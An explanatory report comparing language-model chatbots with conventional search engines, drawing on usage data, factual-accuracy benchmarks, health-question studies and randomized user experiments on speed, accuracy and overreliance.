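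Both sets of records end before most of the current products appeared. The share of ChatGPT sessions with a referral rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7% during the ten months that Shi and colleagues studied, and may have changed a good deal since. Google's rate seems to have changed less. In an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, cited by UCLA Anderson Review, up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to an outside site. Roughly a third therefore led to such a click, which is close to the 31.1% in the earlier records, although the data come from a different company.

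### Is ChatGPT a fifth the size of Google?

Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said in an interview that ChatGPT has reached a fifth of Google's search volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). He also said ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, up 200 million in two months. By Fry's figure, ChatGPT would be far larger than Bing, which has about 5% of the search market according to the journalist who interviewed Fry.

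OpenAI counts only requests that trigger a web search, so the one-fifth figure leaves out drafting and coding, as well as factual questions the model answers from its training, some of which people might once have typed into Google. Google's total, meanwhile, presumably includes navigational searches, which people have little reason to send to a chatbot. ChatGPT's share of the questions people ask online could therefore be well above a fifth.

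It could also be lower, because OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two companies' figures, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out. The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a search. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, made its own estimate in *ChatGPT Has 12 Percent of Google's Search Volume* by applying the categories from OpenAI's study of conversations to ChatGPT's daily traffic. ChatGPT had about 4% of Google's volume if only requests for things like facts, products and recipes counted, 9% if requests for advice counted too, and 12% under a broader definition of what people used to search for on Google.

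OpenAI's count also depends on how readily ChatGPT searches, which the company can change with an update. ChatGPT's search volume can therefore double or halve even if people keep asking the same questions. An analysis by the marketing software company Semrush, described in MediaPost's *Search Fills the Gaps for AI Chat*, found that the share of ChatGPT sessions using web search ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026. The share fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026.

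Google says that its search volume is at a record high. This can be true even if people who adopt ChatGPT search less. In the records of Shi and colleagues, ChatGPT reached at most 7.9% of active households in any month, while Google stayed near 49%, so a fall among new ChatGPT users would barely show in Google's total. Google also credits its own AI tools with a significant part of its growth in queries, according to BBC's *AI challenges the dominance of Google search*. Searches of six to nine words are growing fastest, according to data that UCLA Anderson Review cites, so some people may now be asking Google the kind of question they would ask a chatbot.

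## Which tool gives the right answer to which kind of query?

Surveys and browsing records show which tool people choose, but not whether it gives them the right answer. To test that, researchers put the same questions to a search engine and a language model, without involving users, and mark the results against an answer key. Marking a model's written answer is fairly easy, but a search engine returns a list of links, so researchers have to decide what counts as its answer. That decision can change the search engine's score by 20 percentage points or more.

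Few studies grade both tools' answers to the same questions, and those described here used models from 2024 or earlier. The newer tests grade only the model's answers. The evidence is therefore good for some types of query and almost absent for others.

### Well-known and obscure facts

Researchers use short-answer tests to measure which facts a model can reproduce from its training alone. The best known is SimpleQA, the OpenAI test on which o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses questions that each have a single indisputable answer and were hard for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An ideal model would answer every question it could and decline the rest.

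The original test's 4,326 questions included 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and some answers in its key were wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions, corrected the key and allowed a margin of error on large numbers. One question asks where David Hibbett took a bachelor's degree, and another asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. Very few websites may have the answers to questions like these.

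Haas and colleagues tested 13 models with search off. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 55% correct, while OpenAI's GPT-5 got 51% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 19%. GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 36%, but each was right on 54% of those it attempted. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 44% of all the questions, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4.

The test's main score, called F1, combines the share correct out of all questions (A) with the share correct out of those attempted (B):

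F1 = 2AB / (A + B)

GPT-5 scores 52 and Claude Opus 4 scores 28, so the formula favours the model that guesses more.

The wording of the test's instructions also changes the result. In August 2026, the research group Epoch AI began telling models that wrong guesses carry no penalty, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, its page on how it runs the test. Before the change, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. With the new instruction, models declined fewer than 1% on average. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

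Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer test from a benchmarking firm, gives each model a main score from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer has no effect. The previous version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, drawn from academic and industry sources. When the firm launched the test, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026 the best score was 44.

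| Test | Model alone | Date | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | September 2025 | 55% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% |

The Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from Google DeepMind (2025). The last two rows are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than 12 points.

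Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and has a main score of 67, so about 12% of its answers must have been wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Someone who asked it first and searched only when it declined would still get a wrong answer about one time in eight. Models can err less often by declining more. On the questions it did not get right, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, did so only 8% of the time, so a low figure can simply mean that a model declines nearly everything it can't answer. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score.

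These tests are harder for language models than everyday questions are. Wei and colleagues chose questions that were hard for an LLM, and Haas and colleagues preferred ones that three leading models all got wrong. Nobody removed questions that were easy for a search engine. Every question came with at least two web addresses that the question writers had used as references, so the answer was already on the web. When Haas and colleagues let models use tools such as web search, the scores were nearly perfect.

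Search is therefore still better for obscure facts, although the evidence is indirect. A model that can run several searches and read the pages finds almost all the answers, but nobody in these tests graded a plain list of ten links. A person using such a list might have to open several pages to find, for example, how many games a college player appeared in.

Language models do better on well-known facts. Haas and colleagues note that modern models score so high on older tests such as TriviaQA that the tests no longer separate the leading ones. Developers now need obscure questions to find mistakes. Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test closer to ordinary use, because its questions reflect what many users have shown interest in and Wikipedia has to support every answer. Gemini 3 Pro still made mistakes on it, but 35% fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Google DeepMind.

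Medical diagnosis is a more direct test of how accuracy falls as a subject gets rarer. *Systematic analysis of ChatGPT, Google search and Llama 2* (Sandmann, Riepenhausen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both without search, with Google on 110 medical cases. It counted a disease as frequent if it has more than one new case a year per 1,000 people, and rare if fewer than one per 10,000. Both models diagnosed frequent diseases significantly better than rare ones. Google also did somewhat worse on rare diseases, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one case of dermatomyositis, a rare disease of the skin and muscles, both models missed the diagnosis and the Google search earned almost full marks.

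### Recent facts

Short-answer tests leave out recent facts. The FACTS test, for example, uses only facts that were probably in a model's training data. Search is clearly the better tool for events after a model's knowledge cutoff, because a model alone has no information about them.

The harder cases are facts that people don't realise have changed, such as a tax threshold or the recommended dose of a drug. A model alone may give last year's figure with no sign that it is old. A search engine can also return an old page, though the page may carry a date. Hristidis, Ruggiano and colleagues (2023) checked 60 answers each from Google and ChatGPT in *ChatGPT vs Google for Queries Related to Dementia and Other Cognitive Decline*. They found that 19 of Google's answers had a date within the previous five years, while only one of ChatGPT's had any date.

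### Health questions that may contain a mistake

Many people ask whether a remedy works because they have heard that it does. The most detailed comparison of search engines and LLMs uses questions of this kind. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024; published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025) takes 150 questions from a research competition on health misinformation, 50 of them about COVID-19. Each has a yes or no answer that reflects medical consensus. Examples include whether yoga helps manage asthma (yes) and whether starving a fever is effective (no).

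#### Turning links into answers

The researchers sent each question to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected the top 20 results, excluding advertisements. They split each page into passages and used a ranking model to find the one most relevant to the question. They then gave the chosen passage from each page to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and told it to reply "yes", "no" or "no answer provided" using only that text.

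At each position in the search rankings, 50% to 70% of the results gave the correct answer. The four search engines did not differ significantly, and lower-ranked results were about as accurate as those at the top. The LLMs answered the same questions without any web pages and were right about 80% of the time.

These two figures are not a fair comparison, though later papers repeat them as a clear win for LLMs. A search result that did not address the question counted as a failure. This happened for 15 to 20 of the 50 questions in each set at any given position, so a search engine could not have scored much above 70% even if every page that gave an answer had been right. The LLMs had to answer "yes" or "no", so a model that guessed would have been right about half the time. Among the pages that did give an answer, 80% to 90% were correct, about as good as the LLMs.

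The researchers also simulated two kinds of user, one who trusts the first result that gives an answer and one who reads until three results have given an answer and goes with the majority. The first opened an average of 1.4 to 2 results and the second 4.3 to 5.5, but the first did as well or better. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues report that both were still generally less accurate than the LLMs. The LLMs were therefore probably ahead on these questions, but by much less than in the headline figures. The search engines' scores may also be too low because GPT-3 read the pages and could misread a passage.

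#### The effect of wording

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4, the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They asked each question in three ways: on its own, after a sentence in which the user says they are a non-expert looking for medical advice online, and after a paragraph describing a committee of leading medical experts reviewing the best research.

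On the 50 questions from 2022, the expert wording raised ChatGPT's score from 76% to 90%, a gain of seven questions. GPT-4 barely changed, from 86% to 88%. One of the oldest models, text-davinci-002, fell from 76% to 48% when the question came with the non-expert sentence, which is no better than chance. Ordinary users are unlikely to write an expert preamble, so the score for the plain question is the best guide to the accuracy they would get. The models were still unreliable with the expert wording, and GPT-4 got only 68% of the 2021 questions right.

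Some errors came from misreading the question. When asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, models replied that people should not drink it, but the right answer was yes, because bleach disinfects surfaces. More often, the models contradicted medical consensus. For example, GPT-4 suggested that evening primrose oil may help with eczema.

#### Adding search results to the models

In the last part of the study, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues used a simple form of RAG: they gave five of the models a passage from one of Google's top five results and told them to weigh it against what they had learned in training. On the COVID-19 questions, four of the five models did worse with the passages. On the other two sets of questions, the models mostly improved, and the weakest gained the most. With the expert wording, text-davinci-002 rose from 36% to more than 70% on the 2021 questions.

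For the stronger models, the gains are hard to tell from chance. The researchers made about 150 comparisons (five models, five passages, three sets of questions and two wordings) and list seven as statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The list may be incomplete, because it leaves out the gain by text-davinci-002, which is too large to be chance. The researchers call the results promising but inconclusive.

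The quality of the passages mattered more than whether the model had any. A model given three passages hardly ever failed when all three supported the right answer, but its accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong.

Combining the tools can't help much if they fail on the same questions, so Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also checked how the search engines did on the questions that every model got wrong. On the 2022 set, an average of 60% of the top ten results were correct across all questions, compared with only 4% on the questions every model missed. The figures were 53% and 6% on the COVID-19 set, and 50% and 23% on the 2021 set. But each set had only one to three such questions, and search engines may do better on questions that only one model missed.

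#### The same questions with newer models

Newer models do much better. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, tested 11 chatbots in May 2025 on 150 yes-or-no questions from the same competition. They used almost all of the 2021 and 2022 questions and replaced the COVID-19 set with questions from 2019. When asked the plain question, the chatbots were right 95% of the time in English and 94% in Chinese.

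The two studies can be compared fairly closely on the 2022 questions. With no added context, GPT-3.5 got 76% right and GPT-4 got 86% in the earlier study, while GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 all got 100% in the newer one. The expert wording no longer helped, and with it the average in English fell to 91%. This may be partly because that wording invited the chatbot to admit that it did not know, and Wu and colleagues marked such replies as wrong.

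Wu and colleagues used the chatbots' public websites with default settings, so some chatbots may have searched the web instead of answering from the model alone. The questions and their answers have also been public since 2022 or earlier, and may have been in the newer models' training text. Wu and colleagues did not test a search engine. Still, if about one in eight answers on the web pages was wrong in the earlier study and about one in twenty chatbot answers was wrong in the later one, the newer chatbots are probably ahead on common yes-or-no health questions.

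Some questions assume a false claim, as in "How long should I starve a fever?" These may be harder for both tools than yes-or-no questions that ask whether the claim is true. An LLM may correct the mistake or accept it. A search engine that matches words favours pages with the same wording, some of which will be by people who share the belief. None of the studies here tested questions with false premises.

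### Local and service queries

Hristidis and colleagues compared the two tools in March 2023, when ChatGPT could not search the web. They wrote 60 questions that relatives of people with dementia might ask. Thirty were informational, such as whether high blood pressure may raise the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The other thirty were about services in or around Riverside, California, such as how to find adult day care there and what it costs.

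Three experts in health and social care rated each answer. For Google, they saw only the answer box at the top of the page or, for the 20 questions without one, the title and excerpt of the first result. They rated 58 of ChatGPT's 60 answers as highly relevant. The paper gives two totals for Google, 36 in the text and 45 in a table. For the service questions, the table lists 30 of 30 for ChatGPT and 22 of 30 for Google.

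The experts rated how well each answer addressed the question, not whether it was true. Their ratings therefore do not show that ChatGPT was more accurate, although the paper concludes that it was. ChatGPT cited no sources. Google's answers all came with a website, and most were from organisations the experts considered reliable.

The ratings for service questions may also be unfair to search. Google lost marks because its top result was often the site of a care provider or a referral service. These sites have something to sell, but someone looking for day care eventually has to contact a provider. ChatGPT answered the question about home care by sending the user to the county's Office on Aging, which is good advice, but the user still has to find the office's website or phone number. In Broder's terms, a service query is mostly transactional. A model alone can explain how to choose a provider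 but can't check which ones have places this month.

Few people now face the choice that Hristidis and colleagues tested, because search engines and language models have both come to combine search with written answers. A model without search is still unreliable for local prices and opening hours, because these change and rarely appear often enough in training text.

### Long questions with many conditions

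A conventional search engine handles a few well-chosen words better than a long description. Suppose someone types that for three weeks they have struggled to climb stairs and lift their arms to wash their hair, that their eyelids have turned purple, that they recently changed face cream and that their sister has lupus. The weakness and purple eyelids suggest dermatomyositis, but a medical page on the disease may call them "proximal muscle weakness" and a "heliotrope rash", and so contain few of the user's words.

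BM25, the word-matching formula, gives the most weight to rare words. In this query, "lupus" is one of the rarest, so pages on lupus rank high, although the user mentioned it only in passing. Pages about face cream also rank higher. Words such as "not" and "without" change the meaning of a query, but they are so common that BM25 gives them almost no weight, so someone who asks for a recipe without nuts may get recipes with them.

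Matching by meaning only partly solves this problem. It can link "purple eyelids" to "heliotrope rash", but it reduces the whole description to one list of numbers that reflects its general subject. Pages by people with similar complaints may match that list better than the page that explains the cause. A detail that decides the answer, such as a visa type or an allergy, may hardly affect the numbers.

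An LLM processes the user's entire description and can connect the symptoms to a disease the user has never heard of. Sandmann and colleagues tested this kind of question with 110 cases from German medical casebooks, which they rewrote in a patient's everyday language and translated into English. The books were not free to read online, so the cases were less likely to be in the models' training data. Two physicians rated each suggested diagnosis on a five-point scale.

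The median rating was 4.5 for GPT-4, 4.25 for GPT-3.5 and 4.0 for Google search. GPT-4's advantage over Google was small but statistically significant, while GPT-3.5's was not significant. GPT-4 received full marks for diagnosis in only 18 of the 110 cases. The researchers excluded cases that depend on images or rely heavily on laboratory results, so the study tested first impressions.

The models could also be inconsistent. For one patient with a rare tumour that raises blood pressure, they suggested the right two types of drug but did not warn that giving them in the wrong order is dangerous. When the researchers asked again later, the answer gave the correct order. In the dermatomyositis case, GPT-4 found the diagnosis only after a follow-up question about other possibilities that matched the symptoms.

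These are 2023 models, and we can't tell from the short-answer tests how much newer models have improved on long questions, because only 7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need more than one step. Still, the result suggests that someone who can't name their problem can first describe it to a chatbot to get the technical term, then search for that term, because word matching handles short queries like that well.

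### Questions that need several sources

Questions that need several sources, such as which mortgage to take or what the evidence on a diet shows, usually have no single right answer. Researchers can measure how many topics an answer covers, as Kirsten and colleagues did for AI Overviews and ordinary links, but an answer that covers many topics can still reach the wrong conclusion.

The health study comes closest to testing accuracy. The simulated user who compared three pages did no better than the one who trusted the first, and giving the models three passages at once had no clear effect. So on a yes-or-no question, taking the majority answer from more sources adds little if the sources are no better. But synthesis involves weighing sources and noticing why they disagree, and neither part of the study required that. The study also didn't test a model alone on a question where the evidence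 is mixed.

### Do facts belong to search?

The preference for search engines on facts was reasonable in 2023, when most people formed it. It still makes sense for recent or local facts, because a model alone either has no access to them or may have an old version. It also makes sense for obscure facts, since the best model alone gives a wrong answer to about one in eight specialist questions. Searching also gives users a page they can check, which matters when a mistake would be serious.

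The rule now fails for stable, widely repeated facts. Models seldom get these wrong, while a search engine may return a page that doesn't address the question or is mistaken. The rule also fails for common health questions, even though surveys find that people particularly want a search engine for subjects where accuracy matters. The exceptions are growing, because the share of obscure questions that the best models answer correctly has risen quickly since 2025. Users often can't tell whether a question is one of these exceptions, because a model's answers can be just as fluent for rare facts as for common ones.

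In the table, "search" means a conventional search engine, and the date is that of the evidence.

| Query type | Better tool | Strength of evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, stable facts | Model alone, or no difference | Moderate: models have saturated the older tests, but the tests did not mark search engines | 2025 |
| Obscure facts | Search | Moderate: strong on the models' errors, indirect on how well a list of links would do | 2025–2026 |
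| Recent facts | Search | Strong: follows from the knowledge cutoff | Any year |
| Yes-or-no health questions | Model alone | Moderate: Fernández-Pichel and colleagues marked both tools, Wu and colleagues only newer chatbots | 2024–2026 |
| Questions with a false premise | Unknown | None of these studies tested them | – |
| Local and service queries | Search to find a provider, model alone for general advice | Weak: 30 service questions, rated for relevance and not accuracy | 2023 |
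| Long questions with many conditions | Model alone | Weak to moderate: 110 medical cases, a small difference and old models | 2024 |
| Synthesis across sources | Unclear | Weak: no direct test of accuracy | 2024–2025 |

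## Do people finish tasks better with a chatbot or with a search engine?

People using a chatbot or a search engine can go wrong when they phrase the question, read the reply or decide whether to believe it, and checking the tool's output against an answer key doesn't capture these mistakes. To include them, researchers give people tasks, assign them at random to a chatbot or a search engine, and compare their speed and their answers. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the browsing records, in which people chose for themselves when to adopt a chatbot.

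In the experiments that measured time, people finished sooner with the chatbot. They usually did about as well as people with a search engine when the chatbot's answers were right, but more than half of them accepted the mistake when it was wrong.

### Choosing between two cars

In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service in a city and to choose the better of two SUVs, five times (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer.

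One group used a search tool that returned links from Bing. The other asked GPT-3.5 its questions, and the model answered each one in a paragraph. The researchers call the second tool "LLM-based search", but it could not search the web. It also had no memory of earlier questions.

| | Bing links | GPT-3.5 without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
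| Complexity of queries (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choice, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The complexity score counts how many of five elements a query contained: the two cars, the two measurements and the calculation. People with the search engine often typed the name of a single car. People with the model could ask for the whole comparison at once, which saved about half their time. On the first four pairs, the two groups' accuracy differed by three points, which is well within chance.

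The researchers chose the last pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. For the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller. Of the 51 people using the model, 30 asked only one question about this pair. Most of those who pasted in the task's wording got the wrong answer, while those who rephrased it tended to get the right one. Of the 30, 23 received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. All 11 people who asked four or more questions received correct figures and chose correctly.

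Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check it. They could have noticed the mistake, because the figure was abnormally small for a large SUV, as an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), points out. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable, so the model's users seem to have been unaware that its answers were wrong.

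Whether the model's users did worse overall depends on how often such questions come up, which the researchers set at one in five. If the estimates in the table are exact, the model's users gain 3 points on an ordinary question and lose 46 on one like the last, so they would break even if about one question in 16 were like the last. The 3-point gain may be zero, in which case any such question leaves them worse off. People might also check more carefully when buying a real car. These participants earned a flat $4 with no bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to finish quickly.

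### A look-up, a list of links and a fact-check

The common rule is that people should take facts to a search engine and complex questions to a chatbot. Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) tested this in *ChatGPT vs. Google*. They gave 95 Americans either a copy of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 without web search or a copy of Google's results page, and set them three tasks, each marked out of 10.

The first task was a plain factual question: who was the first woman in space, and how old was she when she flew? Everyone in the ChatGPT group got full marks and the Google group averaged 8.19, although by the rule Google should have done better. Google's first result contained the answer (Valentina Tereshkova, aged 26), but the page mentioned several people, and some participants copied the wrong name.

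The second task was to list five websites for booking a flight from Phoenix to Cincinnati. Both groups scored close to full marks, 9.81 for the ChatGPT group and 9.74 for the Google group. However, most of the ChatGPT group's links led only to a booking site's home page, while the Google group's links led to flights between the two cities. When the researchers gave marks only for links to the right route, the Google group scored 8.88 and the ChatGPT group 5.00.

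In the third task, participants checked three statements from a news article about the 2009 United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen. The Google group did much better, scoring 8.37 to the ChatGPT group's 5.83. One statement gave the conference dates as December 7 to 15, but it ended on December 18. ChatGPT agreed with the false date when the researchers asked whether the statement was true, but gave the right dates when they asked when the conference took place. In the ChatGPT group, 70.8% (34 of 48) marked the statement as true.

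This is some evidence about queries that contain a mistake, which the accuracy studies did not test. The 2023 model tended to repeat a false detail in the question, while a person reading web pages about the conference had a good chance of seeing the right date.

Xu and colleagues conclude that performance was about the same, with average scores of 8.77 for Google and 8.55 for ChatGPT. That conclusion depends on lenient marking of the second task, since stricter marking would give averages of about 8.5 for Google and 6.9 for ChatGPT. The evidence that ChatGPT saved time is stronger. The ChatGPT group took 11.35 minutes over the three tasks and the Google group took 18.75, and the tools' logs also showed the ChatGPT group finishing sooner on every task.

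The rule therefore fails on the factual question, where the chatbot did better, but the experiment had only three tasks, one of each type. The results may reflect the specific questions about Tereshkova and Copenhagen as much as the differences between look-ups and fact-checks. Tereshkova's flight is also famous, and the search engine might have done better on a question about an obscure cosmonaut. Xu and colleagues later added a second experiment and reached the same view of which tasks suit ChatGPT.

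Education also mattered less with the chatbot. In the Google group, people with more education did better on the first and third tasks. In the ChatGPT group, scores hardly varied with education, so people without a doctorate gained most on the factual question. On the fact-check, ChatGPT users did worse than Google users at every level of education.

### Chatbots that could search the web

In both of these experiments, GPT-3.5 answered from its training alone. *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead covers AI search, comparing Bing Chat with the ordinary Bing search engine on 24 tasks of three types. It reports that people made less effort with Bing Chat, had a better experience and found it no less credible. According to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people in that study were more satisfied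 with Bing Chat on all 24 tasks and felt more successful with it, but performed no better.

The largest experiment, *A New Era of Online Search* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), gave practical search tasks to a representative sample of 1,526 Americans, who used either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to find the correct solution, but participants said they preferred Google. ChatGPT users also relied much less on the original web pages. The paper is a seven-page extended abstract from an April 2025 conference, so it tested a version of ChatGPT from early 2025 or before.

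Simmich, Ross and Russell tested more practical questions in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (2025). Between November 2024 and January 2025, they gave 97 adults in Queensland five stories about people who needed a health service or payment. In one, Hamid, a wheelchair user looking for work in a town without public transport, wanted to know whether he could get a mobility allowance and which number to call. Participants used either Google or the free version of Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web.

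Copilot users scored an average of 68.2% across eight tasks and Google users 65.9%, with a clear difference on only two tasks. Among Copilot users, 84% named the right service for applying for aged care, compared with 58% of Google users. Copilot users also listed an average of 4.67 of the six conditions for the mobility allowance, while Google users listed 3.43.

Google's users did better on three tasks, all of which asked for contact details or an address:

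| Task | Copilot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number for the mobility allowance | 64% | 79% |
| Name and address of a nearby mental health centre | 53% | 69% |
| Contact details for the travel subsidy office | 40% | 50% |

None of these three differences is statistically significant on its own, but all are in the same direction and consistent with the earlier conclusion that people looking for a provider should use search.

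The marking probably favoured Copilot. Simmich and colleagues gave points for correct information and deducted none for mistakes, so longer answers had more chances to score. The median answer was 158 characters long among Copilot's users and 65 among Google's, perhaps because Copilot's users could paste in the generated text. However, the choice of Copilot may have put the chatbot group at a disadvantage. In the researchers' earlier tests, every paid tool was substantially more accurate than the free ones, including Copilot, but they could not buy everyone a subscription, so they chose a free tool that needed no account.

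Google's users were also more willing to adopt their tool, by 0.87 points on a nine-point scale, and found it easier to learn. Simmich and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have been less familiar than ChatGPT. These results and those of Kaiser and colleagues show that people don't always prefer the chatbot after using it, even when they did at least as well with it.

### Why a model that scores well may not help its user

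The gap between a model and its user can be large in medical decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read two short stories in which they had symptoms at home, such as a sudden severe headache. For each story, they chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each story, and four others had listed the conditions that fitted.

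The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the stories, the models named a fitting condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming a fitting condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to naming one in a little under half of its answers.

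The conversations show where the correct answers were lost:

| Fitting condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full story | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, of about 26 points on average, came from what people told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant whose story described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and the model answered only those questions.

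Small differences in what people wrote also changed the models' advice a lot. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. The one who also wrote that the headache came on suddenly got the right advice from GPT-4o, which was to seek emergency care. The other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss, of at least 34 points, came after the model had named a fitting condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants finally gave, 38.7% were on the list, so their choices were little better than the full set of suggestions. People without medical knowledge have few ways to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Some participants went by tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty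 confident".

An exam question avoids both problems, because it contains every relevant detail and the examiner marks whatever the model writes. Bean and colleagues compared the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions with the scores of people using the models. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a second language model, did not predict the results either. They named a fitting condition 60.7% of the time, and they did badly on different stories than people did.

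This limits how well Sandmann and colleagues' comparison of diagnoses applies to patients, because researchers wrote the descriptions and doctors judged the output. Only people who know which details to include benefit from a model's advantage on long, detailed questions.

Search engine users face some of the same difficulties, and the control group did badly too. About 43% of all participants chose the right action, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The control group may have identified conditions better because health websites list the typical symptoms of each illness, so readers can compare them with their own, but the experiment did not test this. It also used common illnesses and invented stories, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully.

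### When people accept a wrong answer

Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a tool's wrong answer that they could have checked. The car buyers who trusted the wrong cargo space and the fact-checkers who approved the wrong date are both examples. People using a search engine can also believe a bad page, but they usually see several results and the names of the sites, which give them more reasons for doubt than a chatbot's single fluent paragraph does.

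In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues asked 120 Americans to make three choices between SUVs with the help of GPT-3. A language model assigns a probability to each word or number it generates, and the researchers used these probabilities to colour the measurements in the answers. One group saw red on any measurement with a probability of 50% or less. A second group saw the same red marks, plus green on the other measurements. A third saw plain text.

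On the last choice, where the model's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, as did 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. The colours worked by making people ask again. Among those who began by asking for the full comparison, 2 of 19 with plain text sent a useful follow-up question, compared with 15 of 31 with colours. The colours did not significantly change how people rated the tool.

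The experiment's design made the warning and the second question more useful than they would normally be. The researchers made sure that the model's mistakes had low probabilities, and they gave it the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last pair, so anyone who asked again received the right figures. In ordinary use, a model can assign a high probability to a false statement and may repeat the mistake when asked again. The experiment therefore shows that people will check when a warning prompts them to, but that more than 40% still chose wrongly with the warning in front of them.

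Newer chatbots often include links, which should make their answers easier to check. Yazan and colleagues tested whether people do check them. They showed 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that could search the web. Three of the answers were deliberately wrong. For example, one question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, and the chatbot's answer was Venezuela instead of Colombia. Participants could click a button to see Google's results for the question, and they could also use any other site or chatbot.

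Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people visited a website.

Visiting ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate either, although consulting another AI tool did. The websites did not help partly because Yazan and colleagues wrote questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Participants who checked on Google were therefore likely to see the same mistake again. Checking should help more when the first search result is correct.

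Half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others did. But participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer even when it was right.

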